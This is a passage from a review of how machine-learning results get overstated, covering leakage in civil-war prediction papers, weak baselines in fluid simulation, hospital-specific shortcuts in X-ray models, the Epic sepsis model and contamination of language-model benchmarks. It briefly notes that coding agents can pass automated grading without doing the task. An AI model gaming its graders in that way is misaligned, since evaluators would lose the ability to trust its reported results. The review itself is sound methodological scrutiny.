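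The remaining family covers test sets that do not represent the cases a claim is about. One study of autism diagnosis left out borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose, so its test was easier than real diagnosis. In protein research, a random split can put close relatives from the same protein family in both the training and test sets, although the claim is about unfamiliar proteins. In forecasting, a random split lets a model train on data from after the events it must predict. Forecasting with language models has a newer version of this problem, because their training data may include the outcomes. *NumLeak* (2026) found that the best models could recall past US stock market returns from the date alone, with a correlation of 0.92 to 0.99 between the recalled and actual values.

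### The civil-war studies

Kapoor and Narayanan went further than most reviewers by correcting the errors they found. They examined civil war prediction, where several papers had reported that complex models far outperformed logistic regression, a decades-old method that estimates a probability from a weighted sum of the inputs. Their search found 124 papers. Fifteen of these focused on predicting civil war and used separate training and test data, and complete code and data were available for 12 of them.

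They found leakage in four of the 12, the only four that claimed complex models were superior. All four had appeared in leading journals of political science and international relations.

Muchlinski and colleagues reported in 2016 that random forests, which combine many decision trees, predicted the start of civil wars much better than logistic regression. Their paper did not mention that more than 95% of the values in the test set were missing, or that 70 of the 90 variables had no values there. They filled the gaps by imputation, which estimates missing values from the known ones. They imputed the training and test sets together and let the procedure use the outcome, meaning whether a war began.

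Suppose, for example, that average income is $1,000 a year in the training rows where a war began and $5,000 in the others, and that income is missing from every test row. An imputation procedure that uses the outcomes will fill in values near $1,000 in the test rows with wars and near $5,000 in the rest. A model that has learned to associate low income with war will then predict the test wars correctly, because the imputed incomes leak the outcomes.

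Leakage through many weak variables adds up. Suppose the mean imputed value of each variable differs by 0.3 standard deviations between rows with and without wars. One such variable gives an AUC of Φ(0.3/√2), or 0.58, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. If 70 such variables vary independently within each group, the best combination gives Φ(0.3√70/√2), or 0.96. To avoid the leak, researchers have to fill the gaps in the test rows without using the test outcomes.

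Two of the other papers, by Colaresi and Mahmood and by Wang, reused data that Muchlinski and colleagues had already imputed, and only then split it into training and test sets. Wang had set out to correct other mistakes in the 2016 paper and did not notice this one. All three papers depended on the same faulty procedure, so their agreement only appeared to be independent confirmation.

In the fourth paper, Kaufman and colleagues gave their models every variable in a well-known dataset except the outcome. Some of those variables were records of civil wars from other datasets, so the inputs still included versions of the outcome. Once Kapoor and Narayanan removed these variables, none of the models did better than predicting that each year's outcome would match the previous year's.

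After the leakage was corrected, the complex models no longer outperformed logistic regression in three of the papers. In Wang's paper, their lead in AUC shrank from 0.14 to 0.01. Leakage had also raised logistic regression's scores, but by less. Kapoor and Narayanan suggest that complex models pick up the false patterns more easily. If so, widespread leakage would make a whole field overrate them. Christodoulou and colleagues, whose review supplied the 48 papers from clinical epidemiology, also concluded that machine learning performed no better than logistic regression for clinical prediction.

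Only these four of the 12 papers compared the two kinds of model. With no leakage-free comparison to set beside them, the match between errors and claims is less striking than it sounds. Kapoor and Narayanan also did not run the code of most papers in which they saw no errors, so those papers may contain errors too. The reanalysis undermines the evidence that complex models predict civil wars better, but a better dataset could still reveal an advantage.

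Nine of the 12 papers compared models without a significance test or margin of error. Blair and Sambanis, for example, reported an AUC of 0.85 for their model of how conflicts escalate, but their test data contained only 11 outbreaks of war. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.66 to 0.95, and the model was not significantly better than any of the four models they compared it with.

### Weak baselines in fluid dynamics and machine learning

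Scientists can also overrate a new method, even without leakage, if they compare it with a poor alternative, or weak baseline. Partial differential equations are used to describe how fluids move. Solving them takes a lot of computation, so many researchers have trained neural networks to do it faster. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, reviewed 82 articles that compared the speed of a machine-learning method with that of a standard solver. The machine-learning method was faster in 76 articles and slower in four, and the other two reported similar or mixed results. Of the 76 articles in which it was faster, 60 used a weak baseline.

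The most common fault was comparing a fast, rough answer from a network with a slow, precise one from a standard solver. A standard solver can also run faster at lower precision. In a two-dimensional simulation, making the grid ten times coarser in each direction leaves a hundredth of the points and usually allows time steps ten times as long, so the solver runs about 1,000 times faster. A team that ignores this can report a 1,000-fold speed-up without having improved on the solver. McGreivy and Hakim consider a comparison fair only if the two methods are equally accurate or take equally long. They also require the standard solver to be an efficient one, because some solvers are orders of magnitude slower than the best one for the same equation.

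McGreivy and Hakim reproduced ten of the articles in their review with stronger baselines. In nine, the stronger baseline was at least 100 times faster than the original, and in seven it outperformed the machine-learning method. They chose mainly highly cited articles about fairly simple problems, so the ten were not a random sample. Still, nine of the ten most cited articles in the review had weak baselines. Articles with fair comparisons tended to report smaller gains.

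McGreivy and Hakim also take the small number of losses as a sign that researchers leave failures unpublished. Weak baselines would also lead to few losses, so the count alone cannot prove this.

Liao and colleagues reviewed 107 survey papers on evaluation and found similar problems within machine-learning research. They separate internal validity, whether a result on one benchmark is sound, from external validity, whether progress on that benchmark carries over to other problems.

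Threats to internal validity include weak baselines, faulty test sets and differences in software. In document search, a method from 2004 outperformed every neural method developed through 2019. About 10% of the test images in CIFAR-100, a 100-class relative of CIFAR-10, have duplicates in the training set, and removing the duplicates lowered models' performance by up to 14% in relative terms. BLEU, a standard score for machine translation, can change by 1.8 points depending on details such as whether the program ignores capitalization, while the top two systems on one translation leaderboard were 0.14 points apart.

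Researchers can fix such faults by rerunning the comparison properly, but even a flawless comparison may lack external validity. For example, models with higher ImageNet accuracy did not tend to do better on a large collection of chest X-rays. Most papers give readers little basis for judging external validity. In a random sample of 103 benchmark papers from four major conferences, Liao and colleagues found that more than 65% used three datasets or fewer.

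Reusing test sets caused much less trouble in the work they surveyed. Besides ImageNet and the Kaggle competitions, they list studies of MNIST, of a reading-comprehension benchmark and of the Netflix Prize (a contest to predict film ratings) that found little or no overfitting from test-set reuse.

### Which leaks raise scores most

Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, deliberately introduced mistakes to measure how much leakage raises scores, which the number of affected papers does not show. Roth took 2,047 public tabular datasets, each with a yes-or-no outcome and typically about 1,900 rows, and analysed each one with and without a given mistake. The table shows how much some of the mistakes raised AUC on average.

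| Mistake | Datasets | Average rise in AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling the inputs using all rows | 2,047 | 0.000 |
| Selecting inputs using all rows, on typical datasets | 72 | 0.001 |
| Selecting inputs using all rows, when there are many inputs per row | 49 | 0.018 |
| Stopping training when the test score is best | 2,047 | 0.008 |
| Replacing each category with its average outcome, test rows included | 1,208 | 0.021 |
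| Ignoring the order of events in time | 14 | 0.023 |
| Picking the best of ten model configurations by test score | 2,047 | 0.040 |
| Oversampling before the split, with 2,000 rows | 206 | 0.069 |

Roth found that rescaling the inputs before splitting the data made practically no difference, although textbooks warn against it. Rescaling uses the test inputs but not the test outcomes. Replacing categories with average outcomes, another preparatory step, does use the test outcomes, and it raised AUC noticeably. Roth lists imputation among the harmless steps but did not test it, and the civil-war papers show that it can be very harmful when the procedure uses the outcome and most of the data are missing. For many entries in their list, Kapoor and Narayanan report only that researchers processed the training and test data together, which could be a trivial error or a fatal one.

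Sample size also affects how much leakage raises AUC. Oversampling before splitting the data raised AUC by 0.247 with 50 rows and by 0.069 with 2,000. Selecting inputs on the full data raised AUC by as much as 0.10 on some datasets with about as many inputs as rows, which is common in genomics.

The 0.040 rise in AUC from picking the best configuration is less certain than the number of datasets suggests. Roth compared the best of ten configurations with one picked at random, so part of the rise reflects real differences between configurations. Roth estimates that luck accounts for about 90% of the rise on datasets of typical size and about 10% on those with 10,000 rows. This estimate relies on how much AUC rises when researchers report the best of ten random seeds. That rise was 0.045 in one of Roth's experiments, but in another it was 0.016 for random forests and zero for logistic regression.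 If 0.016 is right, luck explains less than half of the 0.040.

The two procedures may also have differed in some unintended way. With only one configuration to pick, the average difference should have been zero, but it was −0.021. Across 2,047 datasets, that is about 25 standard errors from zero, although Roth attributes it to noise. Roth did not release the raw results with the paper, so outsiders could not trace the cause.

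The experiments with duplicate rows support Kapoor and Narayanan's explanation of why leakage favours complex models. Roth copied some test rows into the training data and divided the average rise in AUC by its standard deviation across datasets. With 10% duplication, the result was 0.44 for logistic regression, 0.90 for random forests and 1.11 for single decision trees with no limit on their size, which can memorise every row.

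Ignoring time order had little effect on most datasets with dates, and the average rise of 0.023 comes from only 14 that had genuine timestamps. The largest rise among them, for credit card fraud, was 0.12 on a sample of 20,000 rows but only 0.013 on the full data. Roth's datasets are also mostly tidy academic ones. The study did not test inputs that reveal the answer, such as the chest drains or the duplicate records of civil wars, which can raise a score almost without limit.

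Roth also tested the margins of error that researchers calculate from cross-validation. The usual 95% interval contained a model's score on separate data only 55% of the time. The folds share most of their training data, so their scores are not independent and the interval is too narrow. Part of the shortfall comes from Roth's test, because the separate data made up half of each dataset and the score on them was about as uncertain as the cross-validation score on the other half. Even with five independent folds, the usual interval would have contained the score on the separate data only about 76% of the time.

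### Checklists and other remedies

Kapoor and Narayanan propose that researchers publish a model info sheet with each paper. Researchers would answer its 21 questions to argue that the training and test data never mixed, that every input is legitimate, and that the test data represent the cases the claim is about. Kapoor and Narayanan applied the sheet to the four civil-war papers and concluded that it would have exposed every leak, but this is a weak test because they already knew what the errors were. Researchers who do not realise that their imputation used the test outcomes may fill in the sheet wrongly, and reviewers cannot check the answers without the code and data.

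In 2024, Kapoor, Narayanan and 17 other researchers published the REFORMS checklist. Its 32 questions cover leakage as well as the study's goal, the quality of the data, the choice of metric, the uncertainty of the results and how far the results generalise.

Kapoor and Narayanan cite a study by Han and colleagues, who found that a checklist was associated with better reporting in preclinical biomedical research. More complete reports make errors easier to find but may contain just as many. Raff and colleagues reviewed 101 papers on scientific rigour in machine learning and noted that many other articles on the subject are opinion pieces, most of which propose remedies "without evidence of effect".

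Reading a study's code is more reliable than reading only the article. Kapoor and Narayanan could not have found any of the four civil-war errors from the articles alone. But reading code is slow, and one of the 12 papers came with more than 10,000 lines of it. Software can do part of the work. Roth cites a program by Urban and colleagues that follows training and test data through an analysis and flags places where they mix. Its warnings were correct 93% of the time.

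Fields that agree on a common problem can let a third party keep a secret test set, as Kaggle does. Researchers then don't have the test outcomes, so they cannot use them to impute, oversample or select inputs. The organisers can still build a leak into the data, for example by including a variable that records the outcome under another name.

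## Models tested at new sites and in real use

A secret test set usually comes from the same source as the training data, so it can contain the same misleading cues. External validation, which scores a finished model on data from elsewhere, can reveal the model's reliance on those cues. Researchers can do this retrospectively, by running the model on stored records, or prospectively, by collecting its predictions as it makes them in daily use.

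### A pneumonia detector that recognised the hospital

For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained a neural network on X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai together. Its AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two sources and 0.815 on those from Indiana.

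The researchers then trained another network to identify the source of an X-ray. It was right for more than 99.9% of the images from NIH and Mount Sinai. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark the patient's left or right side, but most regions of an image were each enough to identify the source. The source also helped to predict the diagnosis, because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% of those from NIH.

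Across the two sources, Mount Sinai supplied 91.5% of the X-rays labelled as pneumonia, and NIH supplied 79.9% of those without that label. A rule that predicts pneumonia for every Mount Sinai X-ray and for no NIH X-ray therefore has an AUC of 0.857, the average of these two shares. Zech and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.861 on the test images for a rule that used only the source.

The network's AUC was 0.931 on the Mount Sinai and NIH images combined, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. Its AUC of 0.815 in Indiana was no lower than these single-source scores, so the network had not become worse at reading X-rays in a new place. Much of the 0.931 came from ranking Mount Sinai patients above NIH patients, and scoring the two sources separately would have revealed this without any data from Indiana.

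Zech and colleagues tested whether differences in pneumonia prevalence cause the problem by building five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each source. In every group, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the two sources varied.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC on new X-rays from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
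| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The internal score rose as the source became more predictive of the diagnosis, but none of that gain carried over to Indiana. It is less certain whether the networks got worse there, because the Indiana data contain only 39 cases of pneumonia and the 95% confidence interval for the lowest AUC runs from 0.552 to 0.730.

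Even within one hospital, an image's source can be a cue for pneumonia. At Mount Sinai, the inpatient wards and the emergency department used portable scanners from different manufacturers. A network could tell the two departments' images apart every time, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%).

### COVID-19 detectors that read the markings on the film

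Early in the pandemic, many teams reported networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt a typical one. Like the original teams, they took the X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one collection, 408 images from scientific articles and websites, and those of other patients from an NIH collection. Any difference between the two collections therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly.

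The networks did very well on held-out images from these collections, but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish images also did well on other Spanish images and poorly on the other collections, even though the Spanish images of ill and healthy patients came from the same region.

The researchers then looked for the cues in three steps:

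1. They made saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel contributed to a network's answer. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often also the letters that mark left and right, arrows drawn on the image, and the image's edges.
2. They trained a generative adversarial network to make X-rays of healthy patients look like those of COVID-19 patients, and the reverse. It changed the cloudiness of the lungs, which is a real sign of the disease, but also the letters and the borders. The detectors reliably changed their answers for the altered images.
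3. They edited images by hand. When they swapped the side markers between an image with COVID-19 and one without, the estimated odds of disease rose about a million times for the healthy patient and fell by a factor of about 280 for the ill one. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only four had a larger effect on the healthy patient's image, and none had a larger effect on the other.

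The third step gives the best evidence because it changes only one cue in the image, although these figures come from a single pair of images. DeGrave and colleagues also checked other explanations. Simpler models lost as much performance as the large network. The labels also differed. The Spanish ones came from laboratory tests, so some patients labelled positive may have had normal-looking lungs. Counting only the patients whose radiologist had noted signs of the disease did not close the gap.

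An external test can also miss shortcuts whose cues carry over to the new hospital. In both the American and the Spanish images, networks could recognise a patient's sex and whether the X-ray beam entered from the front or back. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that genuine signs of COVID-19 account for only a minority of the networks' performance. Their evidence for this estimate is weaker than their evidence that the shortcuts exist, because they did not measure how much of the remaining performance came from cues that carry over.

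### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large American medical-records software company, released a model that estimates each hospital patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it, and Epic reported AUCs between 0.76 and 0.83.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan. The model's AUC was 0.63. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, and the model missed 1,709 of them (67%), although it raised alerts in 6,971 stays. Staff would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. The model identified 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or 7% of all sepsis cases.

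Different labels explain part of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic used billing codes to decide who had sepsis and dated its onset to when a clinician responded, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of US health agencies and left out scores from after a clinician stepped in. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition.

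*Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024) describes another University of Michigan study of the same model, which showed how much the timing of predictions matters. The model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 87% of the time when the researchers counted predictions from the whole stay. The figure was 62% when they counted only predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and close to guessing when they also excluded those made after doctors had begun to act. Once doctors suspect sepsis, they order tests and drugs, and these orders appear in the record that the model uses. This is leakage if the purpose is to warn doctors early. A change of site cannot explain the drop, since the hospital and the model stayed the same.

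In a comparison of nine hospitals, described in the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model also did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that the model's AUC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 across external validations.

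Epic replaced the model in 2022. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* reports that the company also adopted the international consensus definition of sepsis. Hospitals can tune the new version on their past records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed the new version through 227,091 patient visits at four health systems while doctors were using it. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, similar to the 0.83 to 0.86 Epic had found. The old version, run in the background on the same patients, scored between 0.65 and 0.84. When the researchers ignored predictions made after a doctor's first relevant order, the new version still scored between 0.80 and 0.90, so it depended much less on doctors' suspicions.

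The new version still raises many false alarms. With the alert threshold set to catch 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. That threshold was a score of 14 out of 100 in one health system and 37 in another, so a hospital cannot rely on a setting from elsewhere. The study also left out 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, because the model gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count. All four health systems had tuned the model, so the results do not apply to an untuned one.

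A model in daily use can also affect the outcome it is meant to predict. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and these orders were part of the study's definition of sepsis, so the alerts themselves could have caused some predictions to be counted as correct. Sepsis rates stayed at their earlier levels, which suggests that the effect was small. The study did not examine whether the alerts saved lives. As of August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

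TREWS, a competing sepsis model, lost some accuracy in use but still performed fairly well. *Transforming sepsis management*, a 2025 review, lists an AUC of 0.97 in internal tests and 0.88 in a prospective study at five hospitals.

### Predicting who will respond to schizophrenia treatment

In *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models* (2024), Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues tried to predict which patients with schizophrenia would improve on antipsychotic drugs within four weeks, using data collected at the start of five international drug trials. The trials all used the same symptom scale. Inside Precision Medicine reports that the models predicted well for the patients they had trained on, less well in cross-validation within a trial, and little better than chance for patients in other trials. Combining trials for training did not help, according to the University of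 Cologne's *Clinical predictive models created by AI are accurate but study-specific*.

The researchers suggested three explanations: the trials may have enrolled different kinds of patients, they may not have collected the right data, or the outcome may depend on details of how each trial was run. An earlier analysis points to a simpler explanation. Chekroud (2018), in *Why Validation Matters*, used 125 facts about each of 1,511 patients in five antipsychotic trials to predict whether their symptom scores would fall by 25%. The table gives the balanced accuracy, which would be 50% for guessing.

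| How the model was tested | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| On the patients it was trained on | 74.6% to 100% |
| By cross-validation within one trial | 50% to 73.7% |
| On a held-out half of the same trial | 48% to 60.6% |
| On the other four trials (average) | 50.5% to 54.2% |
| On one trial, after training on the other four | 48.9% to 58.7% |

Most of the drop already appeared on the held-out half of the same trial. The trials averaged about 300 patients, so a model trained on half of one learned from about 150 patients, with 125 facts about each, which makes overfitting very likely. Overfitting could therefore explain much of the failure even if the trials did not differ.

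Hieronymus, Hieronymus and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Remission in Schizophrenia Using Machine Learning*, tested whether too many useless variables could explain the 2024 results. They pooled 18 trials and drew the training and test patients at random, so that the two groups did not differ systematically. With 33 input variables, random forests reached a balanced accuracy of 0.61 at predicting which patients would have only mild symptoms after four weeks. Adding 104 simulated variables that carried no information lowered this to 0.53, the figure the 2024 study reported for unseen trials. Useless variables could therefore have caused the whole failure, but the experiment doesn't prove that they did.

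The models of Hieronymus and colleagues also did no worse on new trials. After training on 4,384 patients, a combination of five models reached 0.63 on other patients from the same 18 trials and 0.68 on three trials not used to develop it. The researchers had chosen the 33 variables partly because these looked promising in preliminary analyses, which may have inflated the 0.63. They consider the accuracy far too low for clinical use. The models may also have learned little more than that patients who start close to the cut-off for mild symptoms are more likely to cross it.

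*Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications*, from November 2025, reports a similar result for models that predicted remission in 594 people with established schizophrenia and 323 in a first episode of psychosis. The models had a balanced accuracy of 62.4% to 69% within each group, and 63.5% to 65.7% when the researchers tested each group's model on the other group.

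### Wheat fields and satellite images

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021) collects ten cases of real distribution shift, most of them outside hospitals, in which the test data come from new places, later years or new users. In one task, a model has to find the heads of wheat plants in photographs of fields. A model trained on European fields scored 49.6% on fields in other parts of the world. Those fields might have been harder, so the researchers also trained a model on data that included images from the new places. It scored 63.3% there, which means that unfamiliarity accounted for about 14 points.

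A model's accuracy can be much lower in some regions than it is overall. A model trained on older satellite images to recognise types of buildings and land use correctly classified 53.0% of images from later years, but only 32.3% of those from Africa.

### Finding the cause of a drop

A lower score at a new site does not identify its cause. The table lists an additional test for each of the main candidates.

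| Possible cause | Additional test | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | Change the suspected cue and nothing else | The model's answers change |
| Underspecification | Retrain with new seeds and test every copy at both sites | The copies agree at the old site and differ at the new one |
| Leakage or overfitting in the original study | Repeat the original test with a clean split and legitimate inputs | The original score falls too |
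| Different patients | Compare similar patients at the two sites | The gap shrinks |
| Different labels | Relabel both datasets by one rule | The gap shrinks |

Few studies run more than one or two of these tests. Repeated training is the easiest to overlook because most external validations examine one finished model. D'Amour and colleagues had to train ten copies of their retinal model to show that results on an unfamiliar camera depended on the random seed. DeGrave's team trained and audited hundreds of COVID-19 detectors to account for the same problem, according to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*.

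Researchers can also check whether two datasets differ by training a classifier to tell them apart. Vangala and colleagues did this for the official training and test images of children's lungs. Their classifier had an AUC of 0.697 overall and 0.898 for healthy lungs, compared with 0.542 when they applied it to two parts of the training images. They found no near-copies of test images in the training data, so duplicates are unlikely to explain the difference between the two sets. Such a classifier can show that two datasets differ, but not whether the difference affects the diagnosis.

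Some measures change from site to site even if the model works equally well everywhere. Let p be the share of patients who have the disease, s the share of them that the model flags, and c the share of healthy patients that it correctly leaves alone. The share of flagged patients who are really ill is then

sp/(sp + (1 − c)(1 − p)).

In one of the four health systems that tested the new version of Epic's sepsis model, sensitivity was 0.60, specificity was 0.88 and 6.4% of patients had sepsis, so about 26% of the flagged patients had it. In another, where only 1.8% of patients had sepsis, the same sensitivity and specificity would lower that share to about 8%. AUC does not depend on prevalence in this way, but it falls if the patients with sepsis at a site are harder to tell from those without it.

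### Which results get published

Nobody has a list of all the models in use, so published validations cannot show how often models fail. A hospital where a model works as expected has little reason to write a paper about it, while the failure of a product used in hundreds of hospitals attracts attention. For *WILDS*, Koh and colleagues deliberately included only shifts that caused a clear drop in performance. They left out others, such as some in driving scenes and online reviews, where models still performed well.

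Developers have the opposite incentive when they test their own products, so they are probably more likely to report successes than failures. Wong and colleagues point out that hospitals commonly install sepsis models without first testing them on their own patients, so some failures may also go unnoticed.

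## Benchmarks for language models and coding agents

Developers pretrain large language models on much of the public internet, where most benchmarks also appear. This makes it much harder to find new questions for testing a language model than for a hospital to test a model on patients whose records the developer never had. The leading companies do not publish their training data, so outsiders cannot check whether it contains a particular test.

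In the simplest case of contamination, the model has memorised the answers. A model may instead have been trained on thousands of similar questions, which gives it a real skill but makes comparisons with models that had less of this training unfair. Agents, language models that carry out tasks with tools such as a command line, can also pass the automated grading without doing the task.

### Looking for test questions in the training data

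Developers often delete training documents that share long runs of words with a benchmark. This can miss paraphrases and other datasets built from the benchmark, according to *BAITBENCH* (2026).

Outsiders can check whether a model recites a test question and its reference answer without being given either. A model that does so was almost certainly trained on them. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) applied this check to base models, which are pretrained but not fine-tuned, on 20 benchmarks. Some of the models reproduced complete questions and answers. Giving no credit for those questions lowered some scores substantially and changed the models' ranking. This correction is rough, because a model might have solved a memorised question anyway, or might have learned from a paraphrase that it cannot recite.

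Another check is to hide part of a test question, such as one of the answer options, and ask the model to fill it in. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) tried this on Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. All three correctly filled in the hidden parts of existing benchmark questions far more often than those of newly generated ones.

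Neither check measures how many points contamination adds to a score. To measure that, researchers change the questions. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* reworded 100 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 academic and professional subjects, to refer to things indirectly. The accuracy of six models from 2024 and 2025 fell by 7.0 points on average, and by 19.8 points in both law and ethics. The 100 questions came from six subjects, so a drop of 19.8 points in one subject is only three or four questions per model. Indirect wording may also make a question harder for a model that never saw the original.

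### New questions for an old arithmetic test

A more convincing method is to write new questions of the same kind and difficulty, as Recht and colleagues did with images. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, did this for GSM8K, OpenAI's 2021 collection of school maths problems. People wrote 2,108 new problems without help from a language model. The researchers discarded any problem that a second person answered differently, and after further checks they kept 1,205, which they named GSM1k.

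The new problems seem to be about as hard as the old ones. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, they solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 old ones. Two language models trained on data from before GSM8K also did about equally well on both.

Other models' accuracy was up to 8% lower on the new problems than on GSM8K. At 80% accuracy, chance could explain a gap of about three percentage points between two tests of this size. Nearly all the Phi and Mistral models did worse on the new problems. Models that were more likely to generate GSM8K's text also tended to have larger gaps, so memorisation probably explains part of the drop. Even so, Phi-2, which lost 6%, solved more than half of the new problems.

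The strongest models of the time, including GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no drop. Their developers may have filtered the training data more carefully, or the models may have been good enough to solve the problems whether or not they had seen them. Zhang and colleagues favour the second explanation, because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a drop, and Mistral is unlikely to have filtered the data for that model alone. If they are right, a model can show no drop even if its training data included the benchmark problems.

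Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and filled in each one with 50 different sets of names and numbers. For 21 of 25 models, accuracy on the original questions was above the centre of the scores on the altered ones, often by more than a standard deviation. The drop was negligible for GPT-4o. Changing the numbers lowered accuracy more than changing the names did.

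Contamination could explain this pattern, but so could chance. All 25 models answered the same 100 original questions, and if the numbers in those questions happened to make the arithmetic slightly easier, most models would do better on them without having seen them.

Mirzadeh and colleagues also take the variation in scores between altered versions as a sign of fragile reasoning. One model's best and worst scores on the 50 sets differed by more than 12 points. But each set has only 100 questions. At 80% accuracy, a score on 100 questions can have a standard deviation of up to four points, and the highest and lowest of 50 such scores can then differ by about 18 points by chance.

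"GSM-Symbolic" reports that adding an irrelevant clause to a school maths problem lowered language models' accuracy by up to 65%. The drop looks more like the result of a shortcut than of memorised answers. Ordinary school problems seldom contain numbers that the solution does not need, so a model can learn to use every number it finds.

### Practice on the same kind of question

Many developers now include questions and answers in their pretraining data, or choose the data by how well it prepares a model for popular benchmarks. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They show that it distorts comparisons between models, though they do not regard it as cheating.

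They compared 56 base models with up to 70 billion parameters by fitting the formula

A = α·max(0, log C − c) + θN + r.

Here A is accuracy, C is the computation used in pretraining, c is the point on the log scale at which models start to do better than guessing, and r is the accuracy expected from guessing. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal computation. This lead was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then trained every model further on the same data, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. The lead shrank to half a point on each benchmark, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

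They also recreated the lead by training only one copy of each older model on the practice material. These copies scored 8.6 points higher than the other copies on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K.

A further experiment suggests that practice mattered more than memorised answers. Two other benchmarks are usually scored by checking which of four possible answers the model assigns the highest probability, and newer models did no better than older ones by this method. When the researchers listed the four answers and asked the model to choose one, as MMLU does, newer models did clearly better on the same questions. Memorised answers should have helped with either method.

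These results undermine the claim that newer training methods made better use of computation. The newer models may still have been more useful, since users benefit from a model's practice at maths.

A model's gains from practice can be hard to separate from memorisation. *Soft contamination* examines training data that contain reworded test questions. Models trained on such data also improve on other questions from the same benchmark, but the study calls this generalisation "shallow".

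### Fresh questions from a known generator

A computer program can generate unlimited new questions, so no model can have memorised them. CLADDER, a benchmark from 2023, does this for causal reasoning. A typical question describes which factors influence which others, gives some probabilities, and asks whether an action would make an outcome more likely. Recent models often score over 90%.

Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, found that the question generator leaves patterns in its questions. In one common type, a model can nearly always find the answer by comparing the first two probabilities and checking whether the question says "increase" or "decrease". A simple classifier using only surface features of the text averaged 87%. Four language models that had scored between 52% and 64% exceeded 94% after training on 16,000 examples.

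The researchers then removed parts of the questions, as others had done with the pictures in questions about images. When they removed the description of causes, the scores of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. When they removed some or all of the probabilities, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above the 50% expected from guessing. On CounterBench, a similar benchmark from another team, leading models scored between 48.6% and 52.2%.

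Some of this evidence has other explanations. A model can make a sensible guess when one of two probabilities is missing. A recovery rate of 90% with a drug is probably higher than the unknown rate without it, and if both rates were random, this kind of guess would be right 75% of the time. Such guessing does not explain the scores when all the probabilities were missing. The CounterBench result is also puzzling, because the simple classifier trained on CLADDER scored 79.1% there. If the leading models had relied on the same patterns as the classifier, they should have beaten chance too. Clarke and colleagues still have good reason to say that a high CLADDER score is not evidence of causal reasoning.

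Some recent benchmarks still show a gap between results on familiar and fresh questions, but others do not. *GIM* (2026) compared the results of 47 model configurations on its public and private questions. The correlation was about 0.97, and no model did conspicuously better on the public questions. Only a later comparison could show whether the public questions become less useful as they spread across the web.

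### The first SWE-bench audit

The best-documented failure of a popular benchmark is in coding. SWE-bench, released in 2023, gives a model a real bug report from one of 12 open-source Python projects and the code as it stood before the fix. The model has to fix the bug without seeing the tests that will grade it. Some of those tests check that the bug is gone, and others check that everything else still works. In 2024, OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard measure of coding ability.

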